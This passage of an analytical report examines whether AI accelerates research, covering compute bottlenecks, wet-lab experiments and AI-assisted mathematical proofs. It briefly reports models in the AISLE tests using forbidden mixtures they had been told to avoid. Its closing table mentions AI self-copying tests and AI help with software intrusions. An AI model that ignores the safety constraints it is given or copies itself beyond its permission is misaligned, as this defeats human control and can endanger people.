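It is also hard to tell whether AI is the cause of faster progress at Anthropic. The company said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that progress be twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were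 too weak to be the cause. That change coincided with the introduction of models trained to reason. Anthropic's faster progress, which began in late 2025, may be the same improvement arriving later.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which changes improved each model, who proposed them, and how much computing power each model used, none of which a graph of the results shows.

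### Computing power for experiments

An idea for improving AI usually has to be tested by training a model. If an agent writes the code for 20 experiments in an afternoon and the company has enough chips to run two, the other 18 have to wait. Better programming does not remove this limit on execution unless it reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

The agents in the shadow evaluations left resources unused, so computing power was not the bottleneck. It is more likely to be a bottleneck inside a leading company, where the most important experiments involve large models and many teams want the same chips. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, not to AI research agents.

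Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that computing power and real-world data could still be bottlenecks even if agents became good researchers. If many such bottlenecks remained and were hard to overcome, by Amdahl's law speeding up the other work a hundredfold would make only a small difference. But better researchers might need fewer experiments.

Economists describe this possibility with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are like taxis and drivers: a second driver adds nothing without a second taxi. At higher values, more of one input increasingly makes up for the lack of the other. A common formula for research output Y, with labour L and computing power C both measured relative to today, is

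Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and a is the weight on labour. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × C^(1−a). Kwa cites an estimate of this form by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. The table below uses those weights and holds computing power fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
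|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | No limit |

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the elasticity is below 1. If it is, even a company with unlimited AI researchers would soon reach a limit unless it got more chips.

Published estimates do not settle whether researchers can replace computing power in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of its model gives an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning that researchers can readily replace computing power. Another version, which accounts for experiments on the largest models needing more computing power over time, gives an elasticity of roughly zero, meaning that researchers can barely replace it. Which estimate applies depends on whether useful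 research needs experiments at that scale, and this cannot be determined from the companies' overall spending.

Kwa applies the same measure to a different pair of inputs, coding and other research work, and argues that the elasticity between them is at least 0.5. A lower value would imply that Anthropic's researchers now spend hardly any time coding. The estimate doesn't directly measure whether researchers can replace chips.

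### More researchers or better ones

Adding more agents may not have the same effect as improving each one. More agents can write and analyse more experiments at once, but some experiments have to be done in order because the result of one determines the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research.

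At least on small problems, better judgment can partly replace computing power, because better agents can get more from each experiment. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's runs were still ahead after the same number of experiments, so greater use of computing power doesn't fully explain their lead. Forecasting could also help, since the best model that Bansal and colleagues tested could often identify good changes before anyone ran them.

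It is less clear that this works at the frontier. An improvement to a small model may disappear in a larger one, and finding out requires running the larger experiment. A better researcher might choose the right candidate more often but would still need the chips to test it.

Computing power is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. Using Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of 1, Kwa calculates that eight times the computing power and 3.5 times the effective research labour would make progress 5.1 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress would still be 4.7 times as fast. The dispute over elasticity matters much more if agents multiply research labour by 100 while computing power grows eightfold. Progress would then be about 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, but only 16 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5.

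## AI in experimental laboratories

Many scientific ideas must be tested on physical samples, which an AI model cannot handle without people or machines. A September 2026 survey, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues), suggests that AI is leaving some scientists with more hypotheses than they can test. It covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and was conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

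### What scientists report

Scientists can see fairly easily whether untested ideas are piling up. They have more trouble estimating how many hours AI saves, because they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it, and that guess can be too high or too low.

Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample may overrepresent frequent AI users, because the scientists came from online panels. A backlog can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a grant running out.

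The survey's figures by research stage suggest that work has piled up after the idea stage:

| Answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck moved to a later stage in the past two years | 44% |
| Constraint is physical experiments or data collection | Nearly 25% |
| The same, in physical sciences and engineering | About 33% |
| Spend over a tenth of the time AI saves on checking its output | 89% of those who save time |
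| Spend over a quarter of it on checking | 46% of those who save time |

Although 44% of the scientists said their bottleneck had moved to a later stage, only about a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck. For many of those whose bottleneck moved, the new one is therefore probably something else, such as checking results. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking loses an hour and 45 minutes of that saving.

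Checking a result often means running an experiment. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but finding out whether a predicted protein works usually requires making it. Codreanu told an interviewer that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation (Gamble 2026, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT, which avoids relying on scientists' memory of what they asked. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. When exploring a new direction, scientists often asked the model what to investigate, but when working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The messages do not show what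 happened in the laboratory afterwards.

A laboratory's backlog of hypotheses can grow without discovery getting faster. Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses a month and its staff used to think of four. If AI helps them think of six, they will have 24 untested hypotheses after a year and no more results than before. They benefit only if they can pick out the better ones. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

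Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that researchers have to be selective even before an idea reaches the laboratory, because simulations and model calls also cost money. It recommends choosing ideas by plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove.

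### A standard procedure that GPT-5 improved

In a few studies, researchers have tested a model's proposals on real samples. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a standard cloning procedure. In this procedure, biologists join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria, which copy it. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and used a harmless test system. The final version of the procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of starting DNA.

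GPT-5 proposed the changes and did much of the analysis. Scientists did all the bench work behind the 79-fold gain and uploaded the results. For the joining step, the model suggested eight to ten variations in each of five rounds, using the best results so far. The scientists answered its clarifying questions but gave it no other guidance.

GPT-5's most original idea, a new way to help the pieces of DNA join, raised the yield by a factor of 2.6, while a simpler change to how scientists prepared the bacteria raised it by a factor of 36. The simpler change came from a single round of 13 suggestions. Biologists usually avoid handling the bacteria this way because they consider the cells fragile. OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simple and robust.

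The scientists measured each variation only once in the first tests. The highest of many noisy measurements is often high partly by luck, so even a set of useless changes would produce an apparent winner. When they retested the eight best joining variations, many had smaller effects. The strongest one's effect persisted, and three repeat experiments confirmed the final improvement.

Across both steps, researchers tested 57 suggestions from GPT-5, and only a couple had to work well. If each suggestion had a 5% chance of helping, the chance that at least one of 57 would help is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or about 95%. A model with mostly mediocre ideas can therefore do well when tests are cheap and quick. Nobody asked biologists to propose the same number of changes, so the study does not show whether GPT-5 did better than they would have.

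The result looks very different from the 2025 trial, where bad choices ruined many of the novices' attempts at cloning. OpenAI's scientists could carry out a procedure properly, so the model received accurate results to learn from. When a novice's experiment fails, it is often unclear whether the idea or the handling was at fault.

### Machines in place of hands

OpenAI's partners also built a robot that could follow a cloning procedure written in plain English. They compared the standard method with an early improvement from GPT-5, which multiplied the yield by 2.39 when people did the work and by 2.13 when the robot did. With either method, the robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. The robot was accurate enough to show which method was better, but a laboratory that needed many clones would still have preferred people.

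Automation can greatly increase the number of tests. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In six rounds, the laboratory tested over 36,000 recipes for making protein without living cells and cut the protein's cost by about 40% compared with the previous best. That is about 6,000 recipes a round, compared with eight to ten when people did the bench work in the cloning study.

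DeepTech also describes a November 2026 test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, or AISLE, which measured how well models choose experiments when machines carry them out. An international team connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. The models proposed mixtures, machines made and measured them, and the models used the results to choose the next ones. The laboratories ran 4,079 experiments, averaging about 11 minutes each.

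People still did much of the work. They set the goals, connected the models to the equipment and built simulated versions of the laboratories. They also chose cheap, fast and repeatable chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour, which avoided many of the difficulties of ordinary laboratory work.

The models still struggled to reach a target in the 12 rounds they usually had. With four ingredients, three of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 runs in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met it. GPT-5.5 scored 91 out of 100 for finding good mixtures in simulation but only 16 on the real equipment.

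Human handling errors cannot explain this gap. Measurement noise could explain some of it, because real instruments give slightly different readings each time. It is hard to say how much without scores for human chemists using the same equipment. In *ABC-Bench*, by contrast, a model did better with a real robot than in simulation, but it was following one known procedure rather than searching for a good mixture.

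The AISLE team also tested whether the models noticed faulty equipment. During some runs, the machines began to dispense the wrong amounts of liquid without the models being told. The models got back to the target range in 12 of these 20 runs. Claude retested an old mixture, saw that the result had changed and concluded that something was wrong, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but dismissed it as noise and never recovered.

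Jia and colleagues think the skill that takes people years to learn is finding the cause of an unfamiliar failure. Robots do not remove the need for this skill, and may make it more important if nobody is watching the equipment.

Skill at finding mixtures did not guarantee recovery from faults. Gemini had the highest score for optimising mixtures on the real equipment but recovered in none of its three faulty runs. This could be bad luck, since a model that recovers 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

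The models also broke safety rules. In a simulated test, the team told them in advance which mixtures to avoid, but no model ever reached the target without testing a forbidden mixture. GPT-6 Astra scored 97 for finding good mixtures in simulation and 25 for safety. A laboratory using these models would therefore need a person or separate software to block unsafe experiments.

For now, robots can do only a small part of laboratory science. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, can be extremely expensive and would have much more trouble with animal experiments.

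### Choosing the next experiment

A robot can replace a person's manual skill without replacing their judgement about what to test. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, measured that judgement without any bench work. Their company, Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. It gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, withheld the laboratory's decision and asked what to do next. Biologists checked every task, and graders used 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each. (This is a different test from LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices.)

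GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, although Astra typically took five minutes per task and Opus 35. The other three agents met between 18% and 30%. All five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 criteria.

The agents were worst at making choices. On average, they met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, such as what a measurement represented, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing to or ranking something. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them. Reilly and colleagues say that the agents "excel" at interpreting earlier experiments, but that seems overstated, since they failed more than half of the identification criteria.

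In one task, a compound that killed cells also triggered an unusually strong early signal inside them. The records did not show whether the signal helped to kill the cells or just accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second even though it was the most important one.

Reilly and colleagues then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each. The hints pointed to evidence that Astra already had, without giving the answer. In the cell-death task, the hint was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. With the hints, Astra got all five decisions right.

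| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two drug experiments | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Finding gene transcripts that might code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing a condition for preparing samples | 35% | 40% |

Luck is unlikely to explain why Astra corrected all five decisions, even though it tried each hinted task only once. If it had a one-in-three chance of correcting each decision on a second try without a hint, it would correct all five about 0.4% of the time.

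Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. That is plausible because the hints contained no new biology. But whoever wrote the hints knew the laboratory's decision and could tell the agent what to pay attention to, and knowing that is a large part of scientific judgement. An experienced biologist might be able to give a similar hint during a real project, but a novice probably could not.

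The agents in the shadow evaluations of AI research also misjudged which results mattered. TsviBT (2026) likewise suggests in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* that AI like today's might speed up some biological tasks by 10 or 100 times, but the design of novel experiments only a little.

LabBench's scores also depend on the laboratories having chosen well. An agent could lose marks for proposing an equally good experiment that differed from the scientists' choice. Each agent attempted each task only once. Gamow Labs sells this kind of test data, so it benefits if the models appear to need more of it. The difference between the identifying and choosing scores is more informative than the exact scores, because these problems affect both, though perhaps not equally.

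### Reading raw data

A well-chosen experiment is of little use if the scientist misreads the result. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, which tests how well AI agents interpret results in 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests often use images chosen for scientific papers, which can be much clearer than the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

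BioBasicsBench uses material from real experiments, including microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. According to DeepTech, the agents have to interpret the data, find mistakes and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the points, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. OpenAI warned that the higher score did not mean Astra could make reliable judgements in a laboratory. The models still had trouble with images, checking control samples and using what they knew about the experiment.

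In one task, Astra had to find a bacterial colony with the right DNA. It correctly saw two different patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples and picked the wrong colony. In another, it counted about 12% too many colonies, missing some real ones and counting some empty spots. Because these mistakes partly cancelled out, the 12% error understates how often it miscounted.

Such errors matter more in some experiments than in others. A count that is 12% too high would not hide a 79-fold improvement, but picking the wrong colony could waste every later step, because the scientist would be growing and studying the wrong DNA.

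These skills count as execution, because the scientist has already chosen and run the experiment. But they need no manual dexterity, and even if a robot performs every movement perfectly, the conclusion will be wrong if the model misreads the image. AI could also have misread the photographs that novices in the 2025 trial showed it of their work.

### What AI misses at the bench and in the field

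Some physical work gives a scientist information that never becomes data. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, including neuroscientists, nuclear fusion researchers and a scientist who studies wild primates. Where possible, they visited participants' workplaces and asked them to demonstrate their work.

Participants said that AI could not match the practical knowledge of an experienced person. For example, researchers who make tiny fuel capsules for fusion experiments learn to tell by touch whether a capsule is right. Hou and colleagues point out that even a model trained on video would lack that sensation. This skill is an example of what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. A chatbot on a laptop cannot feel the capsule, though a robot with good touch sensors might eventually acquire some of this knowledge.

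Other obstacles had little to do with the model's knowledge. Scientists wearing protective suits or working in a remote forest may be unable to use a chatbot. Some participants also considered their work too important to risk a mistake by AI. A neuroscientist who implants sensors in a rodent's brain cannot undo a badly placed one, so even a model that is usually right may not be worth using. The retries that make software agents effective are not possible here.

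When the interviewers asked participants to imagine an ideal assistant, they mostly wanted help with the work surrounding the experiment. They suggested systems that could keep track of running tasks, organise the laboratory's knowledge, monitor scientists' health, scout field sites or do chores. An assistant could prevent a failure by noticing a forgotten sample, even if it had neither good ideas nor manual skill.

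Participants' opinions do not measure what AI can do. Most participants were thinking of chatbots, and some of their preferences were about what they enjoyed. One wanted to keep the chance to "do the actual work". But inexperience with AI doesn't explain all of their doubts, because at least five of the 12 used it every day. With so few participants, the study identifies obstacles better than it shows how common they are.

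### Delays that neither ideas nor skill remove

Better ideas and perfect technique would not make cells grow faster. Reilly and colleagues note that cells grow and respond on their own schedules, and that an experiment can take weeks. If a project needs R rounds of experiments, and each round takes d days to plan and analyse and c days to run, the total time is

T = R × (d + c)

In the following invented example, each experiment takes 30 days to run.

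| Change | Rounds (R) | Planning and analysis (d) | Experiment (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 days | 30 days | 210 days |
| Instant planning and analysis | 6 | 0 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| Better choice of experiments | 4 | 5 days | 30 days | 140 days |
| Both | 4 | 0 days | 30 days | 120 days |

Instant planning makes the project only 1.17 times as fast. Choosing experiments well enough to avoid two rounds makes it 1.5 times as fast, so the judgement that LabBench measures matters more here than planning speed. If each experiment took only a day and a half, the original project would take 39 days, and instant planning would cut that to nine.

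The best-known demonstrations use fast experiments. OpenAI chose its cloning procedure partly because each cycle took one or two days, and AISLE's experiments took minutes. AI may therefore speed up work on slow-growing tissue or animals less than these results suggest. Laboratories can reduce the number of rounds by running many tests at once, as Ginkgo's did, but this takes more equipment and materials.

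A lack of supplies can also limit what scientists test. OpenAI says that in the cloning study, the scientists postponed some of GPT-5's suggestions because the laboratory did not have the materials ready. Scientists who share a microscope or another expensive instrument also have to wait to use it.

Some measurements need instruments that do not yet exist. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that biologists cannot yet measure a living cell quickly, in detail and without killing it, though they can manage any two of these at once. To see which genes are active across a whole cell, for example, they usually destroy it, so they cannot watch what the same cell does next. AI might help engineers design an instrument that does all three, but until someone builds it, models will not have those measurements to work from.

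Institutions add further delays. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law to a project in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making that work 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%, since experiments, peer review and other delays would remain. The seven hours a week that scientists report saving are more than 5% of a working week, but saving them does not necessarily finish a project sooner, because scientists may do something else while waiting for results.

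Clinical trials are an extreme case. To learn whether a treatment prevents a disease from returning within two years, doctors have to follow patients for that long. Codreanu told Gamble that clinical testing and repeating experiments are core parts of the scientific method, and that people will still have to validate results, at least in the short and medium term, even if models become very good.

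AI could still reduce the number of trials that fail, even if each trial takes as long as before. If one in ten candidate drugs succeeds, a company has to test ten on average for each success. If AI helped it choose candidates with a one-in-five chance, it would have to test only five.

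## Mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

Mathematicians can test ideas without samples, instruments or patients, and computers can check finished proofs. Mathematics therefore shows what AI can do when there are few practical obstacles to testing an idea. In the second half of 2026, AI helped solve some of the field's most famous open problems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only carries out other people's ideas.

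Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians formalise a proof by rewriting it as code, which Lean then verifies. This saves them from repeatedly checking the same argument by hand. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove.

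### How many problems AI has solved

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. The share matters because a counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, which a computer might find by trying many candidates. If AI's results were mostly counterexamples, they would be weaker evidence that it can construct a general argument. The share does not measure originality, because a proof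 may use only familiar methods and a counterexample may need a new idea.

| OpenAI's October release | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Given to the model | About 4,000 |
| With published results | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases only | 27%, or about 100 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 |

The model fully solved only about 6% of the problems, but failed attempts cost little. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including failures.

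### Carrying out a known plan

Two of the year's largest projects formalised theorems that people had already proved. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

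Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026, and its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

Both projects were execution work, but the agents had to do more than copy. They had to write out steps that specialists had left unsaid. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe human proofs as often incomplete and "saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps". These unstated steps are close to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, much of which AI can make explicit in mathematics.

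AI has also pushed a known technique further. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used an approach Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The new curves do not settle whether ranks have an upper limit.

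### Results that experts did not expect

For some of OpenAI's October results, there was no such plan to follow. The Fourier transform separates a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the fastest known method had taken on the order of n log n steps for n numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes new algorithms for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers that take roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. For a billion numbers, the new Fourier algorithm saves about one step in three trillion, ignoring constant factors.

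The saving has no practical use, but n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible for multiplication, as the mathematician David Harvey noted in October. In November, OpenAI proved a much stronger result for the Fourier transform. Andreas Maier's December article *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* explains that, in the standard linear-circuit model, the transform can be done in about n√(log n) operations, but no fewer. For a billion numbers, that is about a fifth of n log n, again ignoring constants.

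In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult the right ordinary look-up function. In another result, OpenAI's model proved that it could, which Aaronson calls "the opposite of what most of us expected".

The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She still thinks a proof based on a more natural code may exist. Her reaction is good evidence that the model did more than finish a plan that specialists already had.

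### Old tools in new places

Other results combined human techniques in ways people had not tried. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that an OpenAI model disproved this in May with advanced results from algebraic number theory. Its construction gave about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε was roughly 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a human mathematician, soon built on the model's idea and improved the result to about n^1.014.

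Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, pointed out that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also quotes his view that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

Roman Sauer had a similar experience with the October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he described a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative" and repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

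If reusing a known tool in an unexpected place counts as an idea when people do it, it should also count when AI does. Chen and colleagues found that AI research ideas tend to connect separate lines of work. That tendency may be more useful in mathematics, where proof-checking can eliminate the connections that fail.

### Who had the ideas behind the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any given point can stray from a predicted value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had endorsed it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how separate tools compared the proof's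 conclusion with the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs accepted the steps.

In his announcement, Alpöge describes important contributions by both himself and Claude. In a passage quoted by Borretti (2026) in *Re*, he says that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to a comparable situation for the real problem, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". MoveTheNeedle.news says he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The human role also mattered according to Quanta Magazine, which says that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

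On this account, Alpöge chose the goal and the approach, and Claude contributed later ideas and most of the execution. The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, and other mathematicians do not yet have a readable proof to check it against. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

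It is also unclear how new the mathematics is. Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. That leaves a new connection, which fits Alpöge's description of combining two ideas.

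Zador compared five Lean proofs and found that the Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between fields, at 29%. But his software sorted the steps largely by file names, and the proof's length could inflate the number of fields. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that most of the proof is probably unnecessary.

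Zador likens Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves. Searching widely probably helps, but a long proof has too many possible routes to try them all. With just ten plausible choices at each of 50 steps, there would be 10⁵⁰ routes. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results typically took 1 million to 20 million tokens, so OpenAI's model must have been good at choosing which routes to try.

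### What is left of the claim that AI has no ideas

In mathematics, AI can contribute ideas as well as execution, if "ideas" includes ways of solving a problem. The evidence that it can choose which problems to work on is much weaker. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the unit distance problem and the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model.

Mathematicians also invent concepts that make new questions possible. *Mo Putera's Shortform* reports that the mathematician Jared Lichtman considered GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to an Erdős problem worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. A reply to the post notes that research also involves creating definitions and formalisms. A count of solved problems doesn't include this work, whether people or AI do it.

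In most cases, outsiders also cannot tell how much guidance the models received. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results and named no human authors. In September, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, had already started a dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on a rival solution, which built on a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean*.

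### How cheap checking helps

Small errors would normally make a proof of 17 million lines worthless. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the proof would contain 17 errors on average, and the chance of it having none would be about one in 24 million. With Lean, an agent can find and repair a faulty step and keep everything else that has passed. Long chains of work are therefore much less fragile than they were in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

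A checker also makes it worthwhile to try many unlikely ideas, because a wrong proof does little harm and the checker will reject it however convincing it sounds. Some ideas still take a lot of work to test, since an agent has to turn an idea into a proof before Lean can verify it, and a failed attempt does not show whether the approach was hopeless or nearly right.

A human proof without computer-checked code takes longer to judge. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it, and Williams wrote four days later that mathematicians were still working through the draft.

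Automatic feedback alone is not enough. Training a language model also produces a score, yet Epoch AI found that models were poor at inventing a new training method. One likely reason is that a training run can score well by luck, and each run uses expensive computing power. A valid proof, by contrast, stays valid no matter how many attempts came before it, and others can build on it.

### The new bottleneck is understanding

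Lean can establish that a theorem is true without giving a useful explanation of why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no paper for people to read. He joked that it would have exceeded 250,000 pages, then admitted that the real figure was about 60,000.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that these results should not count as proofs, because a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection is about what mathematics is for, and it does not make the theorems less certain. But it does matter for judging AI's ideas, because nobody can tell how original an argument is until someone understands it.

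In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it well. AI may also do some of the explaining. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and GPT-6 Astra assembled an explanation of one part from claims scattered through the text.

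Understanding also affects what people can do with a result. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them could find some.

### Why success may not carry over

Williams suggests that the ability to solve very hard mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. A model might prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because a wedding has no exact definition of success and depends on guests and suppliers whose answers the model can't look up.

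The mathematical problems had precise statements, and much of the knowledge needed to solve them was already in writing. A wrong attempt harmed nobody and used up no materials. In experimental science, an AI system might have equally good ideas, but tests are slower and harder to interpret, so it would get far fewer chances to find out which were right.

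## What the cases share, where they differ and how to measure it

AI helped at different stages in the nine cases, and different obstacles prevented a better result. The table below sorts those obstacles.

| Case | Where AI helped | What stopped or delayed the result | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past weapons programmes | Nowhere, since all ended before chatbots | Missing know-how and poor organisation | Manual skill, judgement, resources |
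| Written biology plans | Collecting and combining published knowledge | Critical errors and weak original designs | Idea, judgement |
| 2025 laboratory trial | Probably cell culture and some early steps | Wrong choices of DNA and failed bench work | Idea, manual skill |
| Software flaws | Finding flaws and carrying out intrusions | For defenders, checking reports and writing fixes | Resources and permission |
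| Self-copying tests | Most single steps, and by 2026 the whole chain against easy targets | In 2025, unreliable set-ups and identity checks | Computer work, permission |
| Research ideas | Proposals that reviewers found novel | Methods that worked less well than reviewers expected | Idea |
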